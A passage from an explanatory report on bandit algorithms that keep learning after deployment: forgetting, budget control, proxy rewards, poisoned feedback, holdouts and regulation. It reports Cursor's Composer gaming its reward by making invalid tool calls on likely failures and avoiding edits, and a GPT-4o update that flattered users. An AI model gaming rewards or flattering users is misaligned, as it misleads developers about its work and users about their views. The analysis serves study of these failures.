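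The cap also doesn't apply to A itself. When the router uses a model again after an idle period, the published algorithm discounts A for the entire period. After 3,000 idle requests, the old data keep about 0.01 per cent of their weight, so the next estimates depend almost entirely on a single new answer. D-LinUCB prevents this estimator windup by restoring the penalty as it decays.

### Keeping to a budget

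The budget controller keeps a running average of costs, giving 95 per cent weight to the previous average and 5 per cent to the latest cost. After each request it adds 0.05 × (average cost/ceiling − 1) to κ, which stays between 0 and 5. When the average cost exceeds the ceiling, κ rises and expensive models become less attractive.

Whenever κ is above zero, the router also excludes any model whose price is more than 1/(1 + κ) times that of the most expensive one, so even a tiny positive κ excludes Gemini. Under the tightest ceiling, $0.0003 per request, one answer from Gemini raises the running average by 2.5 times the ceiling. The router then can't use Gemini again until κ returns to zero.

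Taberner-Miller tested this with 1,824 prompts from nine public benchmarks. All three models had answered every prompt in advance, and a fourth model, DeepSeek-R1, had scored the answers from 0 to 1. Each simulation had three phases of 608 requests and was repeated 20 times.

In the price test, Gemini became almost free in the second phase and returned to its old price in the third. The table shows average spending in the third phase as a multiple of the ceiling.

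| Ceiling per request | No forgetting or budget control | Forgetting only | ParetoBandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.0003 | 1.09 | 5.50 | 1.04 |
| $0.00066 | 0.61 | 4.13 | 1.00 |
| $0.0019 | 3.26 | 4.93 | 0.95 |

Forgetting without budget control increased spending under all three ceilings. Discounting makes the estimates noisier and the exploration bonuses larger, so the algorithm chooses an expensive model more often. When one model costs 530 times as much as another, choosing it occasionally by mistake is enough to exceed the budget. Sending 11 per cent of prompts to Gemini would by itself cost 5.5 times the tightest ceiling.

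Even with the correct new prices, a version without the budget controller spent 1.44 times the tightest ceiling and 2.14 times the middle one in the third phase. ParetoBandit adjusted to its actual spending. It also used the price cut to raise average quality by 0.071 under the tightest ceiling.

### When a model gets worse without warning

In another test, Mistral's score fell to 0.75 in the second phase, about 18 per cent below normal, while its price stayed the same. Under the middle ceiling, the router reduced Mistral's share of requests from 71 to 50 per cent. When Mistral's quality returned to normal in the third phase, its share rose only to 54 per cent. Average quality over all requests was 0.885 in the first phase and 0.863 in the third.

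Mistral's reduced score was below Llama's average, but the router still used Mistral often. Some of this use was probably reasonable, because Llama does badly on certain prompts. Much of the rest occurred because the router was still relying on old data. Observations lose half their weight in 231 requests, so over a phase of 608 requests, data from before the latest change carry about 46 per cent of the weight on average. These older data slow the router's return to a recovered model as much as its move away from a failing one.

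Taberner-Miller repeated the test with other drops in quality and defined recovery as reaching 97 per cent of the original average quality. The router recovered from drops of up to about 17 per cent within 608 requests of the model's return to normal, and from drops of up to about 30 per cent within 1,216 requests. After the most severe drops, average quality was about 93 per cent of its original level at 1,216 requests and was still rising.

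The exploration bonus contributes little to this recovery because α is only 0.01. For a model that handles half of all requests, the bonus is about 0.004. Even at the cap it would be about 0.06, while the fixed part of the price term alone lowers Gemini's score by 0.17. Most of the recovery came from prompts that the router was still sending to the affected model. If the router had stopped sending prompts to a model, it could take a long time to detect that the model had improved.

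ParetoBandit uses forced exploration for newly added models, sending them 20 requests regardless of their score. In the tests, the router adopted a good, cheap fourth model within about 142 requests and rejected a bad one. ParetoBandit does not force exploration of existing models, although they can also improve.

### Tuning forgetting and exploration together

The discount factor also affects how much the router explores. For a model in regular use, the bonus is roughly proportional to α√(1 − γ), so cutting the effective memory to a quarter doubles the bonus unless the designer also halves α. Taberner-Miller therefore tuned α and γ together, comparing 42 combinations.

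When combinations were judged only on unchanging data, the best one had γ = 1 (no forgetting), because forgetting only adds noise when nothing changes. Learning systems are usually tuned on past data that contains no change, which therefore tends to remove their ability to adapt.

Taberner-Miller's second criterion was the average reward after Mistral's score suddenly fell to 0.50. Some combinations of α and γ do better on one criterion and worse on the other. When plotted, the best trade-offs form a curve, and the method picks the point on it farthest from a straight line between its two ends. This gave α = 0.01 and γ = 0.997, which reduced performance on unchanging data by only about 0.08 per cent.

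Forgetting may cause a larger loss in other settings. In this test, the router started with knowledge from more than 8,000 earlier prompts, scaled to count as n observations for each model. After T requests, this knowledge has a weight of nγᵀ, while new data have a total weight of (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) if the router uses the model every time. Taberner-Miller chose n so that the two weights would be equal after 500 requests, which gives n = 1,164 for γ = 0.997. The starting knowledge was accurate and reduced the noise in the early estimates, and a run of 1,824 requests is too short for ordinary LinUCB to gain much from its longer memory.

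The value of γ also doesn't measure how fast the models change. When Taberner-Miller allowed 1,000 requests for the new data to catch up, the method set γ to 0.994, the lowest value in its range. The goal was slower adaptation, but the effective memory became shorter because n had risen to about 68,000 and the router had to discount much more starting knowledge.

The method also doesn't account for how often failures happen. Two services with the same models would get the same γ even if one had a failure every day and the other one a year, although the second should discount old data more slowly.

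None of the comparison algorithms in the main experiments combined the budget controller with γ = 1, so those experiments don't isolate the benefit of forgetting. The tuning simulations did include that combination, and forgetting improved the response to Mistral's failure. This is probably because, with γ = 1, the router would have the equivalent of about 930 observations of Mistral after the first phase and would need as many new ones to move its estimate halfway to the new quality. With γ = 0.997, moving it halfway takes about 231 requests.

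Taberner-Miller simulated all the drift by altering a fixed table of scores and did not test the router on live traffic. In the simulations, every answer received a score immediately. A live service may get ratings for only some answers, often with a delay, but the router discounts older data with every request, whether or not it is rated. If one request in ten received a rating, the effective memory would contain about 33 ratings to estimate 26 weights for each of three models. The discount factor γ would have to be much closer to 1, and the router would react more slowly. Taberner-Miller lists tuning γ for such conditions as future work.

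### Live tests of forgetting

Published live tests of discounted or sliding-window bandits appear to be rare. The live bandit tests that companies publish usually compare a complete system with an older one. For example, the test at Target by Rath and colleagues compared LinUCB with a fixed order of panels, so it didn't measure the effect of forgetting old data.

*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a live system in which LinUCB chooses among five push messages, with 10 per cent of choices made at random. The random choices keep producing data about every message, which helps detect changes, but the study is about which reward the system should optimise. *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) reports a successful live test on a fantasy sports platform, where the system personalised part of the catalogue for more than six million users. The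 paper lists discounting, sliding windows and change detection as possible future improvements.

*Learning Deployable Causal Action Geometry under Temporal Non-Stationarity* (2026) handles drift in another way, with a pricing system at the shopping platform Taobao that learns from past records. The system assumes that overall demand changes over time but that the way sales respond to price keeps roughly the same shape. Like the methods that separate changing from fixed features, it keeps old data useful by modelling what stays the same. In a live randomised test, it raised the value of sales by 1.16 per cent and the number of purchases by 1.70 per cent. The system isn't a bandit with discounting or a sliding window, so these results don't show how well those methods would do.

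A direct test would run the same algorithm on two random groups of visitors, with γ below 1 for one group and γ = 1 for the other. Each copy would have to learn only from its own group. Reliably detecting a difference between click rates of 5.0 and 5.1 per cent takes about 750,000 visits per group, which a large website can collect quickly. It is harder to make sure the test includes the kinds of change that normally occur on the site. The copy with γ below 1 should do slightly worse if nothing changes for two weeks, but it could do much better if tastes shift on the second day.

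## Reliability of systems that keep learning after deployment

A regret bound limits the total reward that a learner loses over a whole run. People who rely on a deployed system also need to know how badly it can do in a given week, for a given group of users or in a single decision, which the bounds don't cover. The bounds also assume that the reward measures what the designers want and that the feedback is honest, and most assume that any drift comes from outside the system.

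### What a regret bound leaves out

On a site with 10,000 visits a day, a million rounds last 100 days. A total regret of 7,000 clicks over that period could mean a loss of 0.007 clicks on every visit, which nobody would notice. It could also mean a loss of 0.1 per visit for one week and none on the other 93 days, or a loss of 0.7 per visit for 1 per cent of visitors and none for the rest.

Regret also depends on how the designer scales the rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, one round adds at most 1 to the regret, however bad the outcome. Suppose a medical system counts a death as a loss of 1 and a mild side effect as a loss of 0.001. A thousand mild side effects then add as much regret as one death, and a regret bound can't show whether that weighting is acceptable.

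*Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter standard. With high probability, the expected loss in every round must stay below a limit that shrinks over time. The best achievable limit after t rounds is of order 1/√t, or about 0.001 after a million rounds. Algorithms that permanently eliminate inferior actions reach this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. UCB-type algorithms whose bonus grows with time don't meet the standard, because they never stop retrying inferior actions.

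This standard assumes that rewards never change, and no learner can meet it if rewards can jump at any time. Suppose the featured story's reward drops from 0.8 to 0.2 while an alternative's stays at 0.5. A learner that was right to feature the story will earn 0.3 less in the next round than the alternative would have, because it has no data from after the change. Permanently eliminating an action is also risky when rewards drift, since that action may later become the best.

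D-LinUCB has the opposite problem, because it eventually retries every action, even one that has always earned zero. This does little harm if the action is showing a dull story. If the action is giving a treatment that harms patients, someone has to remove it from the available actions, or the algorithm will keep retrying it.

### Delayed and proxy rewards

The outcome that matters often arrives too late to learn from, so designers use a faster signal instead. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, an August 2026 study from the online marketplace Thumbtack, describes a case where the faster signal was misleading. The company wanted its push messages to produce conversions, such as bookings, within 30 days, but it rewarded its system for a signal observed on the same day.

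Users who gave the same-day signal were more likely to convert, but when the researchers ranked the five messages by each measure, the rankings were almost opposite, with a correlation of about −0.8. For example, message A might get 30 per cent of recipients to open the app that day and 2 per cent to book within a month, while message B gets 20 per cent to open it and 3 per cent to book. People who open the app may be more likely to book under either message, but a bandit rewarded for opens will send A, even though B produces more bookings.

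Five messages are too few for a firm conclusion. If the two rankings were unrelated, there would still be about a 7 per cent chance (8 of the 120 possible orderings) of a correlation of −0.8 or lower. The researchers also call the case an anecdote.

Their tests with known outcomes are stronger evidence that such reversals can happen. In one simulation, the proxy had a correlation of 0.77 with the true outcome across users but ranked the actions in reverse order. Optimising the proxy gave results 50 per cent worse than choosing actions at random.

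A reversal also occurred in an experiment with public data on forest types, which used a classifier's confidence as the proxy. Increasing the weight given to rare classes in training, a routine adjustment, took the policy that maximised the proxy from 50 per cent better than the best fixed choice to 83 per cent worse. At an intermediate weight, the policy was already 27 per cent worse, although the correlation across individual cases was still positive, at 0.32.

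In a later live test, Thumbtack used a reward that the researchers had chosen with these checks. Data from the randomised messages suggested that a one-day reward would have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days. But the new system did not improve the overall business result, which the researchers attribute to messages that were too similar to make a difference for most of the users who converted. They did not randomly assign users to the old and new rewards, which would have been the direct test.

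Waiting for the true outcome means learning from older data. On the site with 10,000 daily visits, a learner with an effective memory of 100,000 rounds uses data that are ten days old on average. If rewards arrive 30 days late, the average age rises to 40 days, and no choice of γ can bring it below 30. If the learner counts age from the original visit, each observation also arrives with only 5 per cent of its full weight. In the Thumbtack simulations, a bandit with a 14-day delay had not converged after 60 days.

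A short deadline can distort the reward too. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code-completion system that records a rejection if the user hasn't accepted a suggestion within ten seconds. A programmer who takes twelve seconds to check a long suggestion counts as having rejected it.

A learner that writes its own answers can also exploit gaps in how the reward is recorded. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report an example in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Composer is Cursor's coding model, which is updated from user feedback as often as every five hours. It calls tools to read files and run commands, and the developers at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If a success counts as +1 and a failure as −1, a task with a 20 per cent chance of success has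 an expected reward of −0.6, which is worse than having the example discarded.

In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward. They argue that exploiting the reward is harder in live use than in simulation, because real users want their tasks done. This is plausible for broken code, but live use doesn't help when users like the behaviour that causes the problem.

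The best safeguard against a misleading proxy is to keep choosing some actions at random and compare them on the slow outcome. If a system sends 10,000 messages a day and chooses among five versions at random for 10 per cent of them, each version gets 200 random sends a day. Separating conversion rates of 2 and 3 per cent by two standard errors requires about 1,950 sends of each version, or ten days of sending followed by a 30-day wait for outcomes. The comparison has to be repeated because the relation between proxy and outcome can also drift.

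### Drift that the learner causes

Most models of drift, including that of Hu and colleagues, assume that rewards change regardless of what the learner does. But showing a reader the same kind of story every day can bore her or make her like it more.

Suppose a serious story has a click rate of 0.5 and a sensational one 0.6, but each sensational story lowers the click rate of the next story by 0.2. The sensational story's click rate is always 0.1 higher than the serious one's, at 0.6 versus 0.5 after a serious story and 0.4 versus 0.3 after a sensational one. A learner that considers only the current round therefore always picks the sensational story and gets a click rate of 0.4, although always showing the serious story would get 0.5.

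The learner's dynamic regret is zero because it picks the action with the highest true reward in each round. Discounting doesn't help, since the estimates are correct for the conditions the learner has created.

Liu and Jia (2026), in *Bellman-Centric Learning*, study a linear bandit in which the last M actions change the current rewards. They compare the learner with the best sequence of actions over the whole run. Their algorithm, RSM-LinUCB, estimates θ much as LinUCB does but also plans ahead, taking into account how each action affects later rewards. Its regret is of order

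d·R·S·(M + 1) + σ·d·√T,

where R limits how strongly past actions can amplify rewards. In earlier bounds, the cost of memory grew with √(MT). Here it is a separate term that hardly grows with the length of the run. In simulations with artificial data, regret was at least 61 per cent lower than for the competing algorithms, and in a test on managing a language-model server's cache it was at least 20 per cent lower.

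The guarantee requires that the designer know exactly how past actions change rewards and that these effects end after M rounds. Both assumptions are reasonable for a cache. But nobody has a formula for how past actions change readers' tastes, and some of those changes may be permanent.

Planning ahead also creates a new risk. If outrage makes readers click more next week, a learner that maximizes total clicks over time is rewarded for provoking it, even with stories that earn fewer clicks today. A learner that maximizes only the current round's clicks may have the same effect on readers, but its objective does not reward the additional clicks next week.

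The learner's choices can also change the contexts. In *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution*, Poon, Dai and colleagues (2025) use LinUCB to choose a language model for each step of a conversation. If the user is dissatisfied, the next prompt includes the previous answer. LinUCB's confidence bounds remain valid in this setting. They measure performance by "myopic regret", which compares each choice with the best model for the current prompt. They argue that this is the practical option because predicting how prompts will develop is infeasible. But if a bad answer confuses the rest of the conversation, myopic regret counts only the loss at that step.

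Research on performative prediction studies the same kind of feedback in repeatedly retrained systems. Suppose a site predicts a click rate of q for a story and shows the story to that share of visitors, and the true click rate is 0.2 + 0.5q because wider exposure raises it. Starting from q = 0.8, retraining gives 0.6, then 0.5, and gradually approaches 0.4. At 0.4 the prediction is exactly right, but retraining does not test whether showing the story to 40 per cent of visitors is a good idea.

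Randomizing the choice of story on individual visits doesn't reveal this kind of harm. In the example with sensational stories, a randomly chosen visit usually follows a sensational story, so the sensational option still looks better. To detect the harm, a holdout has to keep each user on a fixed policy for a long time. Readers who see only serious stories would then click at a rate of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for everyone else. This comparison also fails if users influence each other or if writers change what they produce for the whole site.

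### False and unusual feedback

A short memory makes a learner easier to mislead. Suppose one story's ratings average 0.8, an alternative's average 0.5, and someone submits m false ratings of zero in a row for the first story. Its discounted average falls to 0.8γᵐ, and if we ignore the exploration bonus, the learner switches to the alternative once this drops below 0.5. With γ = 0.99, that takes 47 false ratings. For other values of γ near 1, it takes about 0.47 times the effective memory. With a plain average of 10,000 earlier ratings, it would take just over 6,000.

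If a fixed share f of all ratings are false zeros, both averages settle at 0.8(1 − f), and the story loses its lead only if f exceeds 37.5 per cent. A shorter memory makes the learner more vulnerable to bursts of false ratings but doesn't change the long-run effect of a constant share.

If the learner plays a story every round, a single false rating that is too low by 1 lowers the discounted estimate by 1 − γ at first, then by (1 − γ)γ, and so on. These errors add up to 1 over time, whatever the value of γ. A small γ gives the learner a short memory, which concentrates the error in a few rounds, where it is more likely to change the learner's choice.

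The risk is greatest for small groups. If every hundredth visitor belongs to a group and γ = 0.99, the group's latest rating carries 63 per cent of the total weight of the group's data, ignoring the penalty. A single joke rating or accidental click can then decide what the next member of the group sees.

Forgetting helps the learner recover. Once the false ratings stop, their weight fades, and the story's exploration bonus grows until the learner eventually shows it again. But an attacker who keeps watching can keep the story suppressed with few false ratings, because the learner retries it only occasionally and by then has little old data to outweigh them.

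Change detectors can be even easier to trigger. After 1,000 ratings averaging 0.8, twelve false ratings of zero in a row push the GLR statistic above a threshold of 15. In Huang and colleagues' design, the learner would then delete its data on every action.

Corruption-robust bandit algorithms limit how much one observation can change the estimate, for example by giving less weight to ratings in directions where the learner has little data. Their regret bounds typically grow with the total amount of false reward, so these algorithms limit the damage but don't prevent it. A simpler measure is to count only one recent rating per account, so that the attacker in the first example would need 47 accounts instead of one.

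All such protections slow adaptation to real changes. Forty-seven disappointed readers can produce the same ratings as 47 fake accounts, so telling them apart takes other information, such as account age or a second measure of quality that is harder to fake.

### Tests that go out of date

A test before release evaluates the policy the learner has at that time. If the learner has an effective memory of ten days, data from before the release account for 37 per cent of the total weight after ten days and 5 per cent after 30. By then, the policy depends almost entirely on feedback collected after the test.

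In *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) use data from completed experiments to predict which bandit policies will do well. They note that this method evaluates a fixed rule, while a bandit's rule changes with every reward. They also simulated the policies for 500 rounds, using the same reward probabilities that had generated the original data. They describe this simulation as a best case that does not represent deployment under drift.

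Developers can instead test the learning procedure by simulating what may happen after release. The ParetoBandit tests simulated price changes and failing models. A fuller set of tests would include bursts of false ratings, delayed rewards and groups that leave and return, but it would still cover only the changes that someone thought of.

Another option is to test every update. Before releasing a new version of Composer, Jackson and colleagues check it for significant regressions on a set of evaluations. In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, users' dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and the measure of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent. But a release every five hours means about 33 a week. If each one made the model 0.1 per cent worse at something, a single check would probably not detect the change, but the losses would add up to more than 3 per cent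 within a week. Each version therefore needs to be compared with a fixed older version as well as the previous one.

Tests can also miss the same problems that the reward misses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

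The offline evaluations and a live test with a small number of users looked good, but the live test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was not an independent check. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

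OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Because this was a single large update, OpenAI had a clear earlier version to restore. In a system that learns continuously, a harmful change may have built up over weeks, making it harder to tell which version to restore.

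### Holdouts, limits and rollback

An operator can check the learner by comparing it with a holdout group that always gets a fixed policy. A larger holdout reveals problems sooner. If the site with 10,000 daily visits holds out 5 per cent of its users, the holdout gets 500 visits a day. With click rates near 0.5, a loss of 0.05 per visit reaches two standard errors in less than a day, and a loss of 0.01 takes about 21 days. If the loss affects only a subgroup that makes up 1 per cent of visitors, the holdout gets just 5 relevant visits a day, and even a loss of 0.05 takes 84 days. Daily checks need a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, so detection would take longer still.

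The fixed policy can also serve as a fallback, but it protects users only while it remains acceptable, and a policy that nobody updates becomes outdated as rewards drift. Algorithms that must stay close to a baseline, such as Dri-MED, have the same weakness. The operator therefore has to check the fallback on current data too.

Limiting how fast the policy can change gives people time to notice a mistake, but it also delays useful changes. Suppose a story gets 90 per cent of the traffic when its click rate drops from 0.8 to 0.2, and the alternative earns 0.5. If the story's share can fall by only 10 percentage points a day, starting the next day, the system loses about 13,500 clicks before that share reaches zero. Without the limit, a learner with γ = 0.99 would lose about 21. Such limits make sense when a wrong change would do much more harm than a late one.

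If a policy has an effective memory of ten days, collecting feedback all day and updating the policy once a night makes the data behind each choice only half a day older on average. Nightly updates also let the operator test each version before releasing it.

RSM-LinUCB changes its policy only when the determinant of V has doubled. With six features and R = λ = 1, this happens at most about 105 times in a million rounds. The rule doesn't work with discounting, because V stops growing and its determinant may never double again. The policy would then stay fixed while rewards drifted. A discounted learner instead needs to update its policy on a fixed schedule or when a test detects a change.

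Rollback is easy to prepare for in a linear bandit. With 50 features, saving D-LinUCB's full state every hour for a year takes less than 400 megabytes. However, restoring an old copy doesn't undo the learner's effects on users, and the old policy may no longer suit current conditions. If the operator leaves a faulty reward in place, the restored learner will make the same mistake again.

### Rules for systems that continue to learn

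Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The systems must perform consistently throughout their life, and their protections must include, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust.

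The provision covers drift that the learner causes in its own contexts, for example when a biased policy determines which users return. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, likewise treats feedback loops as a source of distribution shift. Article 15 gives no numerical limits, so a developer must decide how much loss is tolerable after a change and for which groups. A regret bound would be weak evidence of consistent performance, for the reasons given above.

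These duties don't apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For systems covered by the product laws in the Act's Annex I, *Article 15* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the date as 2 August 2028. The Act also provides for reports of serious incidents and for monitoring after release, partly to catch risks from systems that continue to learn, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

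The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers get approval for planned changes in advance. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) recommends that a manufacturer describe the planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. A 2022 US law provides the legal basis for such plans.

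The previous version (2024) of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* explicitly included changes that software makes automatically, which it called "continuous learning". The FDA asked for acceptance criteria to be set in advance. For a bandit that recommends treatments, a plan could list the permitted treatments, the range of γ, the tests for each nightly update and the conditions for returning to the fallback.

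The 2024 version also guarded against a gradual decline in standards. A manufacturer seeking clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one must use the existing device as it was before any changes under its plan. Comparing each new Composer release with a fixed older version follows the same principle.

### What carries over to language models

Language models that developers update from user feedback share some of the limits of bandits. The developers see reactions only to answers the model gave, so they don't learn whether users would have preferred a kind of answer it has stopped giving. Ratings are noisy, and averaging more of them means relying on older data. If users' needs keep changing, some loss will continue, as it does for a bandit under steady drift. Random holdouts and comparisons with outcomes that take longer to appear work the same way for both.

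The regret bounds and confidence intervals do not carry over to language models. They assume the reward is a linear function of a modest number of known features, or a simple transformation of such a function. A language model has billions of adjustable weights and chooses among a practically unlimited number of answers, so it has no small matrix V that shows which kinds of answers it has tried too rarely.

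Discounting has no exact counterpart either. In D-LinUCB, the weight of a false rating shrinks by a known factor each round. Jackson and colleagues train Composer almost entirely on feedback to its current version, but each update starts from the weights that earlier feedback produced, so an old mistake can persist after the data behind it are no longer used. It may not fade with time, and the developers may have to retrain the model or restore an earlier version.

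When a bandit chooses among a few fixed language models, as in ParetoBandit, much more of the theory applies, although the rewards are only approximately linear. The operator can inspect each model's reward estimate, limit its share of traffic or remove it. Errors in the reward remain a problem in both cases. If users reward flattery, a router will learn to favour the most flattering model, and faster forgetting will only make it switch sooner when a more flattering one appears.
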